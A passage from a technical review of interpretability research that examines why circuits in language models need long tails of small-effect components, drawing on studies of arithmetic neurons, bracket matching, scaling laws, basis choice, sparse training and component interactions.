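| Remove further leading patterns, then combine bounds on row differences | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 |
| Apply the row-difference bound to each matrix in turn | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four remainders | 2,732 |

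The bounds are loose because they allow every small error to push in the same direction. The same problem would arise in a circuit with 10,000 omitted edges, each changing the logit difference by 0.001, up or down. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case it is 10, almost three times GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI. Ruling out the worst case requires knowing something about how the small effects combine.

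The apparent noise in the attention calculation also had some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the remainders with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. Small effects that look random can therefore combine in ways that an estimate based on their average size misses.

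This argument matters most to someone who needs a guarantee. A researcher who wants to explain only typical behaviour can measure the combined error and accept it if it is small. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases.

Later work has used proofs to compare explanations and to measure interactions between features. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on an algebraic task. Earlier researchers had given conflicting explanations of how these networks work, and the paper's new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than theirs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) showed how, in principle, to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an SAE-like network that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features.

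The crosscoder proof keeps only the feature with the largest contribution to each MLP neuron and treats the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, that feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution magnitude. The proof therefore treated most of the input as error and could not produce a meaningful guarantee for the full model. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions between features raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In the middle layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. At least some of the interaction between features therefore depends on how researchers extract the features.

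## The view that the tail is many narrow mechanisms at work

A component can also have a small average effect because it contributes to the behaviour on only a few prompts. If a model has thousands of such components, a circuit that omits them leaves out part of how the model produces the behaviour. The evidence for this view is indirect, because it comes from studies of arithmetic, bracket matching and training, not from the tail of a faithfulness curve.

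### Many circuits on one prompt

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a model as a huge number of circuits, many of them active on any given input. Some are common, such as a circuit that starts new sentences with a capital letter. Many others are probably so specialised that they matter on almost no inputs. GPT-2 small, for example, has neurons for particular tokens in the footer of Etsy's terms and conditions.

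Nanda expects a model given an IOI prompt to use circuits that recognise English, predict that a name comes next, favour common names and favour names that have already appeared. Patching between matched prompts cancels out many of these circuits, but not those that respond to particular names, since the two prompts contain different names. Nanda offers this as a way to think about patching and does not claim that niche circuits make up the tail.

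### Steady and occasional effects

Suppose a steady component adds 0.01 to the logit difference on every prompt, while an occasional component adds 1 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.01, so a ranking by average effect doesn't distinguish them. A leaky component could also have this average if its effects were random and positive about as often as negative.

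| | Steady | Occasional | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of total absolute effect on the 1% of prompts with the largest effects | 1% | 100% | about 4% |

The standard deviation separates the steady component from the other two, but only the last row separates the occasional component from the leaky one. An effect confined to a few prompts can also be harmful, as with the interference weight from "IN" to "utions". Researchers therefore need to find what the affected prompts have in common, then check whether the component raises the right answer on new prompts of that kind.

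Components that act only occasionally are hard to find in small samples. With 200 prompts, there is a 13% chance that the occasional component never acts and appears to have no effect. Otherwise it acts about twice, and its average effect has a standard error of 0.007, almost as large as the average. Detecting it with a significance test corrected for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would require about 2,300 prompts. A filter meant to remove noise would therefore remove many narrow mechanisms too.

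The ranking formula also matters. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, first rank neurons by the mean of their attribution scores plus one standard deviation. This favours inconsistent effects, although they say it favours consistent ones. The steady component would score 0.01 and the occasional one 0.11. Their second stage ranks the best 2,000 candidates in each layer by average patching effect, which would rank the two components equally.

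### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. They studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They identified a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 by patching whole heads and MLP layers. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer.

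Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in those 16 MLP layers. For each of the four operators, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operator were not important for any other.

One of these neurons is active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those results. Others respond to a range of values for one operand, a pattern of digits or a remainder after division. Together, a few such neurons can identify an answer that none of them specifies alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results ending in 8 and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

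To label the neurons, they compared the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly with the prompts covered by each rule, and assigned the rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. This gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons. They tested the labels with two ablations:

- They set all neurons with a given label to zero. Accuracy on prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts.
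- For each prompt, they removed neurons whose rules covered it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

Steady components could not produce this selective damage, because removing them would affect covered and uncovered prompts alike. However, some of the rules are broad, such as "the first number is even", which covers half of all prompts. The 3,200 neurons also have the largest average effects, and the faithfulness test ablated nearly all the others in those layers. The study shows that a model can divide a task among thousands of specialised neurons, but not that the neurons further down the ranking are specialised too.

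### Later work on arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, explain addition through a representation that many neurons share. They found that three models represent a number a roughly as a combination of a itself and

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

These values trace a generalised helix, in which the period of 10 encodes the last digit and the period of 2 encodes whether the number is even. To add a and b, the model combines their helices into one for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

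When Kantamneni and Tegmark mean-ablated all but 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, or 1% of the total, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those 4,587 neurons with values calculated from the helices preserved about 75% of the performance. A neuron that seems to detect results ending in 8 may therefore just be responding to the helix's period-10 component. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the models may also use other methods.

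The helix explains less in a newer model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) searched the 3,840-dimensional residual stream of Gemma4-12B for directions that control the answer. Swapping the values along sets of 22 such directions between two problems also swapped the complete answer in 69–86% of cases. The 11 directions closest to the periodic patterns produced only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. The result supports a compact shared representation of the answer, but most of that representation is not periodic in Gemma.

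Other work supports the heuristics account, but with a couple of heuristics rather than many. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. When two metric lengths were nearly equal, two cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 76% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, while the true difference between the quantities explained 2%.

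Only one of these results, from Naganna and colleagues, directly concerns lower-ranked neurons. In Llama-3-8B, they compared the most important neurons for the same problems written as equations, Python code and word problems. The overlap was greatest for the top 50–100 neurons per layer and declined as they included more. They conclude that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format, as the narrow-mechanism view predicts. But random errors in the ranking would also reduce the overlap among weak neurons. Even among the shared neurons, on average only 31% were labelled with the same types of rule in all three formats.

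### Sound and faulty components in bracket matching

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which many components push towards different answers. They gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, unfinished lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing brackets. Each ending is a single token, so the model must choose among four tokens. All the models had perfect accuracy with one or two brackets, but most had low accuracy with three or four.

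Rai and colleagues tested each component separately by converting its output directly into logits and checking whether the right token scored highest of the four. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 attention heads and 858 of the 131,072 MLP neurons were right at least 70% of the time for at least one number of brackets. Only 7 of those heads and 6 of those neurons reached 70% for more than one number. One head was right almost 100% of the time for all four, while the full model averaged 96%.

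Rai and colleagues say a component implements a "sound" mechanism if it is accurate for several numbers of brackets, and a "faulty" one if it is less reliable. Most components promoted wrong tokens along with the right one. In their account, the model makes errors when the faulty components outweigh the sound ones. They use "interference" to mean this competition, not the overlap between feature directions discussed in the previous section.

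They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% with three and four brackets. The other models improved similarly, except that GPT-2 small still failed with four. Strengthening 20 heads left general coding performance almost unchanged in two of the three models tested and raised it from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama2-7b. The same method raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7% but barely changed Llama3-8B's accuracy on subtraction.

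These results show that a model can contain good mechanisms that have too little influence on its output. They are weaker evidence that it contains many narrow mechanisms. Each accuracy test used prompts that all had the same right answer, so a neuron that always favoured three brackets would score 100% on the three-bracket prompts and 0% on the rest, and would count as specialised without detecting anything. Many of the 852 neurons in CodeLlama that passed for only one number of brackets may be like this. The 13 components that passed for more than one number are better evidence, because their output must depend on the prompt.

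The improvement also came from a few heads. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads was enough with three brackets, whereas strengthening 60 neurons had no effect. Rai and colleagues used synthetic prompts, which they say may have exaggerated the benefit, and they assumed that components' contributions to the logits add up.

### The quanta argument

A more general argument for narrow mechanisms comes from scaling laws, the regular decline in a model's loss as its size or training data grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this decline with three premises:

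1. Models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks.
2. Models learn the skills that reduce the loss most first, which in the simplest case are the most frequently used.
3. The frequency with which text requires each skill follows a power law.

If the k-th most used skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and every skill reduces the loss equally where it applies, then a model with the first n skills has an excess loss of

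L(n) − L(∞) ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)), summed over k > n, ∝ n^(−α)

If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls with model size at the same rate. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that rate, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills, so most skills in a large model would be rare.

The evidence for discreteness is mixed. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks with power-law frequencies. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the explanation can work, but they designed the data to have the required structure. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several skills contribute to predicting these tokens, which they call polygenic. They say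 their riskiest assumption is probably that discreteness is universal.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on ordinary text in over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell during a limited period and then levelled off. The times of these falls had a heavy-tailed distribution, close to a power law, which largely determined the shape of the overall loss curve. But they fitted each fall with a smooth S-shaped curve that could be steep or gradual. They also did not examine which components changed, and a sudden improvement on one token may involve many partly learned mechanisms.

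To test whether the frequency of skill use follows a power law, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared skill. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. They consider the two values consistent because the uncertainty is at least 0.2, but the difference has a large effect on the tail. Halving the excess loss would take 18 times as many skills at −1.24 and 4,200 times as many at −1.08. The scaling law itself does not establish that discrete skills exist, because *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistics of the text to predict how loss falls with more data, without assuming such skills.

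Frequency is also only part of what determines the order of learning. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a priority for each skill:

priority = share of examples that need the skill / difficulty of learning it, given the skills already learned

A skill needed in 1% of examples would be learned before one needed in 5% if the second were ten times as hard. In an artificial task with equally difficult skills, the more frequent ones tended to be learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When some skills built on others, the order depended on how often each appeared. Minniti and colleagues have not tested this on natural language. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the original model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls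 during training.

### From skills across text to components in one behaviour

Even if all three premises hold, they describe skills across all text rather than components within one behaviour. The derivation assumes that each prediction depends on at most one skill. If that were literally true, IOI would need only one skill, and the theory would predict no tail of skills within it. A tail within IOI requires polygenic predictions, which depend on several skills, and the theory does not specify how many skills each prediction would use or how unequal their contributions would be.

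In a small example, Minniti and colleagues approximated a three-layer transformer that spells out numbers in words. Their approximation has 39 units and uses about six of them for an average prediction. Its top choice matches the transformer's 84.7% of the time. This is consistent with several mechanisms contributing to one prediction. But the method builds its model from on-off units, so it cannot show that the original network is divided in the same way.

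Skills also differ from components, since one skill may use many components and several skills may share a component. A skill that is rare in ordinary text can be active on every prompt built from a fixed template, where it would look like a steady component.

For IOI, narrow mechanisms would probably have to depend on details that vary within the template, such as the names. If the prompts use 100 names equally often, a component that helps only when "Mary" is the right answer acts on one prompt in a hundred. Researchers could test for such components by finding a separate circuit for each right answer. Each circuit should reach 95% faithfulness with far fewer edges than a circuit for all the names if name-specific mechanisms make up much of the tail, but should need about as many if the tail consists of steady components.

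### Separate mechanisms or one mechanism spread thinly

Small effects can add up to something useful without coming from separate mechanisms. Suppose a model calculates one quantity and 1,000 neurons each pass on a thousandth of it. Removing one neuron barely affects the behaviour and removing all of them destroys it, but there is only one mechanism to explain. The net benefit that Turner and colleagues measured among small virtual weights is also compatible with a single mechanism of this kind.

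The selective damage in the arithmetic experiments is some evidence for the narrow-mechanism view. If every neuron passed on a fixed fraction of the same quantity, removing the neurons labelled "even" would not harm performance on problems with even numbers more than on other problems. But removing neurons that read different parts of one helix would also cause selective damage. The arithmetic results therefore rule out the simplest version of a single spread-out mechanism, but not a shared representation read by specialised neurons.

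A table of effects with a row for each prompt and a column for each component would help distinguish these cases. If one mechanism is spread evenly over many components, the columns are proportional and a single pattern describes them all. If the components work independently on different prompts, describing the table takes about as many patterns as there are mechanisms. Neurons that read a shared representation could require any number in between, because even a few shared dimensions can support many rules.

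The number of mechanisms sometimes depends on how a mechanism is defined. Nanda gives the example of a model that starts sentences with a capital letter by using a separate neuron for each letter of the alphabet, and asks whether this is one circuit or 26. Researchers can treat it as one circuit when explaining the rule, but they have to keep all 26 neurons to reproduce the model's output on every prompt.

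## The view that the tail comes from the choice of units and from training

The number of components in a circuit also depends on the units used to describe the network. A compact computation can look like thousands of small effects if it is spread across many of those units. Ordinary training may also produce a long tail because it does little to concentrate each computation in a few places. Most of the researchers who produced this evidence wanted smaller or more readable circuits and do not offer their results as an explanation of the tail.

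### One direction shared among 100 neurons

Suppose 100 neurons jointly carry one quantity s, which is +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. Each neuron has an activation of 0.1s, and later layers multiply each activation by 0.2 and add the results, so the logit difference is 2s. Changing the subject from plural to singular lowers the logit difference by 4, and patching one neuron lowers it by 0.04, which is 1% of the total effect. A circuit therefore needs 95 of the neurons to reach 95% faithfulness.

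The 100 activations also form a vector, s · v, where v = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1) has length 1. If we rotate the coordinates so that v is the first axis, the first coordinate equals s and the other 99 are zero. Patching that one coordinate lowers the logit difference by the full 4, so the circuit now needs only one unit, although the model is unchanged.

The effects can be unequal. If v points in a random direction and later layers read along it, neuron i contributes a share of vᵢ². On average, the largest 12 or so of the 100 neurons account for half the effect, and about 55 account for 95%. One direction can therefore produce both a few large effects and a tail of small ones. Conversely, a single active neuron becomes 100 small effects in randomly rotated coordinates.

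Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured something similar in a trained network. Their five-layer model writes simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at any position. They trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers, then recorded which dense neurons were active together with each sparse neuron. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a given sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a given dense neuron. These figures measure joint activity, not effects on the output, but they suggest how one unit's contribution can be split into 20 smaller ones.

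### MLP activations and MLP outputs

Researchers can describe an MLP layer by its activations or by its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP computes 14,336 neuron activations, h₁, h₂ and so on, and combines them into an output of 4,096 numbers:

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

where wⱼ is the fixed vector that neuron j writes. If g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the output, neuron j contributes approximately

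hⱼ · (w₁ⱼg₁ + w₂ⱼg₂ + …)

A single neuron's effect counts as one effect when the units are neurons, but using output numbers as the units splits it into up to 4,096 pieces, which can have opposite signs and largely cancel.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of MLP activations with circuits of MLP outputs on subject–verb agreement. They used four types of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each type, they scored the units on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. The circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller, and the factor was similar in Gemma-2-2B.

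Their explanation is that the activations are a privileged basis. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons. The output coordinates are not privileged in this way, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it could leave the model's behavior exactly the same while changing what each coordinate means.

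### Relevance patching

Arora and colleagues shortened the circuits further by changing the scoring method. With integrated gradients, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. They then used relevance patching (RelP), which scores components with the gradient of a simplified model. The simplified model gives the same output on the current prompt, but it holds parts of the calculation constant:

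- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. RelP treats that size as a constant.
- An attention head takes a weighted sum of information from earlier positions. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- A neuron in Llama's MLP computes h = σ(a) · a · b, where a and b are linear functions of the input and σ is an S-shaped function. RelP treats σ(a) as a constant.

A component's score is the change in its activation multiplied by this simplified gradient. The researchers use the simplification only for scoring, and they test the resulting circuit on the original model.

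RelP also applies a "half rule" in the MLP, which halves the gradient at each product of a and b. Otherwise, multiplying the input by the gradient would count the product twice. For example, with σ(a) fixed at 0.5, a = 4 and b = 3, the neuron's activation is 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6. The scores would be 6 through a and 6 through b, which add up to 12. Without the half rule, the score for a path through five MLPs would be 2⁵ = 32 times too large.

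With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. That is less than 0.05% of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons, even counting the same neuron at two word positions as two units. RelP also needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in these experiments. Since the model and task stayed the same, much of the tail among MLP outputs must have come from the choice of units, and some of the rest from the scoring method.

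The change in scoring method matters less for larger components. On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which uses whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and plain attribution patching had the same average distance from the full model (CMD) for Llama 3.1, 0.08.

A circuit that looks small when researchers count its neurons can still have a long tail of connections, or edges. In the neuron test, Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working. They then ranked the edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. It took about 100,000 of these edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness.

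### What error terms leave unexplained

Circuits built from SAE features also need fewer units than circuits built from neurons. On the same four sentence types, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes explained half of Pythia-70M's performance, compared with about 1,500 neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 and 50,000.

Part of this gap probably comes from their definition of a neuron. They counted any coordinate of a component's activation vector, whether or not a nonlinear function had acted on it, so the coordinates of an MLP's output are neurons too. Arora and colleagues found that these output coordinates are much less sparse than the activations inside the MLP.

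The feature circuits also contain error terms, the parts of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Each error term counts as one node but is a whole vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M. Including an error term restores all of these numbers while adding only one node to the circuit, and it doesn't explain what they represent. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit could become. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

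Suppose faithfulness levels off at 0.7 however many features a researcher adds, and the other 0.3 depends on the error terms. The ranking of features would then seem to have a short tail, but only because it leaves out the error terms' contribution to the behaviour.

The results also provide little evidence about the last few percent. The main comparison is at half of the model's performance, and the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. They evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early components respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

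### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights into parts instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

For each piece, v determines what it reads from the input and u determines what it writes. A separate network estimates which pieces matter at each position in the text. The goal of training is to keep the model's output roughly the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

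This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Bushnaq and colleagues count two pieces as important if they cancel out, so that removing either one alone changes the prediction but removing both does not.

One study decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position.

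| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

About 2% of the pieces are therefore enough for a working language model, but it predicts only as well as the original did after roughly the first 10% of its training compute. The loss is lower when the supposedly unimportant pieces are only partly removed, which suggests that they contribute something together. The decomposition also fails under strong enough attacks. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps.

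### Adversarial training

Changing the training gives a more direct test of whether a long tail is necessary. Elimadi started from one copy of GPT-2 small and trained several versions on the same billion tokens. The standard version learned only to predict the next token. The adversarial versions also had to predict it after an attack shifted the token vectors, within a set limit, in directions that increased the loss. All versions still favoured the right name in over 99% of IOI prompts.

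| Training text and method | Edges for 70% | Edges for 85% | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, standard | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| OpenWebText, adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FineWeb, standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| FineWeb, adversarial | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The difference appears only at high faithfulness. At 85%, none of the adversarial models needed fewer edges than its standard counterpart. At 95%, the six adversarial versions trained on OpenWebText each needed 2,000 edges, while the standard one needed 16,000. Noise in a single curve could not easily explain this agreement.

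However, these are the sizes at which F first reaches each target, and the main adversarial model drops below 95% again before recovering at 8,000 edges. If we require a circuit to stay above 95% as it grows, the advantage falls from eightfold to twofold. The fourfold advantage at 90% does not have this problem, but it depends on small differences, because the standard model already reaches 89% with 2,000 edges.

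The adversarial model also needs fewer edges than the standard model for 95% on Greater-Than, 2,000 compared with 8,000. But it scores lower on that task, 0.442 compared with 0.671, and a weaker behaviour may take fewer edges to produce.

Elimadi connects the experiment to earlier evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition. On IOI, 1,196 SAE features were active in the adversarially trained model and 1,612 in the standard one. If fewer features share the same space, they should interfere less. The shorter tail is therefore also consistent with the interference view, and training may determine how much features interfere.

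### Training with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced their models to use few connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each of which required choosing between two continuations.

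For each task, they mean-ablated everything outside a candidate circuit and searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a given loss. The target was usually 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 86%. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an interpretable role, which is not true of dense models.

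On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss on code. This factor was roughly the same at every target loss, so the tail remained in the sparse models. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by adding edges. If a dense model needed 160 edges for one target and 1,600 for a stricter one, a sparse model would need 10 and 100, so the stricter target would still take ten times as many edges.

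Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an equally capable dense model. The researchers have not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But some of these circuits did not work the way the full model does.

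In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled a new mechanism out of parts that served other purposes.

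Another test used a simplified version of IOI with "him" and "her". The search used only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it almost no probability, so they implemented a rule that the full model was not using.

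Normalisation can also hide a tail. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.02 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 1, and everything else in the final vector has a length of 10. After the model rescales the vector to length 1, the useful part is about 0.1. If a circuit keeps only five of the nodes, their total before rescaling is 0.1. If pruning also shrinks everything else to a length of 1, the useful part after rescaling is still about 0.1, so the circuit gets the same score despite losing 90% of the contribution. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

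Drori blames the pruning method and does not reject sparse training. Drori's replication also used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the circuit for the pronoun task required about 100 nodes with it.

The circuits that Korznikov and colleagues found in their story model should be interpreted with similar care. They built a separate circuit for each of 15 prompts, and 14 of these reached 95% of the full model's probability for the right word with at most 50 neurons. The median was 12. They used zero ablation and subtracted no baseline, and the model was already at least 80% confident on every prompt. The architecture also limits the tail, because only 40 MLP neurons can be active at any position across the five layers. A circuit for one prompt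 can omit every neuron that matters only on other prompts, so 12 neurons per prompt could still add up to thousands across a varied dataset.

### From retrained models to ordinary ones

A sparse model trained differently from the original may solve the same task in a different way. If it does, its short tail is weak evidence about the original model's long one. Even if the two models have the same accuracy or loss, the original might spread the same mechanism over more edges or use extra mechanisms that the sparse model never learned.

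Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the mechanisms in sparse and dense models are related. In one sparse model, a circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

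They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, predicting a colon, worked less well. These experiments covered a few important signals and did not test whether the dense model's weak components have counterparts in the sparse one.

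Changing the units avoids this objection because the model stays the same. But narrow tasks make almost any set of units look good. In the agreement prompts, little matters except whether the subject is singular or plural. Mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so a circuit only has to carry that one distinction. If researchers could choose the units after seeing the task, they could pick the single direction that separates the two cases and report a circuit of size one. Neurons and SAE features are a fairer choice because they are fixed in advance, but a fair test also needs varied text.

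Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of up to 128 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that often matter together. They used ten million prompts, mostly from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematical text, to find the groups and another ten million to test them. A group explained a set of layers if it passed two tests. Removing it had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while turning off the other MLP neurons in those layers had to largely preserve the prediction. The second test also kept a few neurons that ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

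Some groups were very small. One group of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the same six layers, was enough to make the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". But only 10.3% of the new prompts had a group that explained even one layer, and 3.3% had one that explained at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. Shilov and colleagues note that the other prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons or on groups that their search missed.

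## What happens when small-effect components are removed together

When a researcher removes many weak components at once, the result depends on what their small effects are. Suppose 1,000 components each have a measured effect of 0.002 on the logit difference, up or down. If these effects are measurement errors, removing all the components changes nothing. If they are leakage with random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically 0.002 · √1000, or about 0.06. If they all support the right answer, they add up to 2, more than half of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI. Components can also be redundant, so that removing any one has no measurable effect but removing the whole group has a large one.

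| Origin of the small effects | 1 removed | 10 removed | 100 removed | 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage with random signs | ±0.002 | ±0.006 | ±0.02 | ±0.06 |
| Contributions that add up | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Redundancy (any 100 of the 1,000 are enough) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The third row fits both many narrow mechanisms and one mechanism spread over many units, so joint removal cannot distinguish those two.

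A faithfulness curve roughly shows the effect of removing many small-effect components together. On Elimadi's IOI curve, ablating the 24,491 lowest-ranked edges together lowers F by 0.09, though some of their effects may cancel. The tail matters a little as a group, but a few hundred misranked edges could account for most of the drop. Removing most of the virtual weights from Turner and colleagues' one-layer model also did little harm.

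### An OR and an AND

Joint effects can differ from the sum of single effects because components interact. Let D be the drop in the logit difference when a researcher patches corrupted values into the clean run. The interaction between components A and B is

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose A and B together contribute 2 logits. In an OR, they contribute the full 2 logits if at least one of them has its clean value. In an AND, both must have their clean values.

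| | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| AND | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

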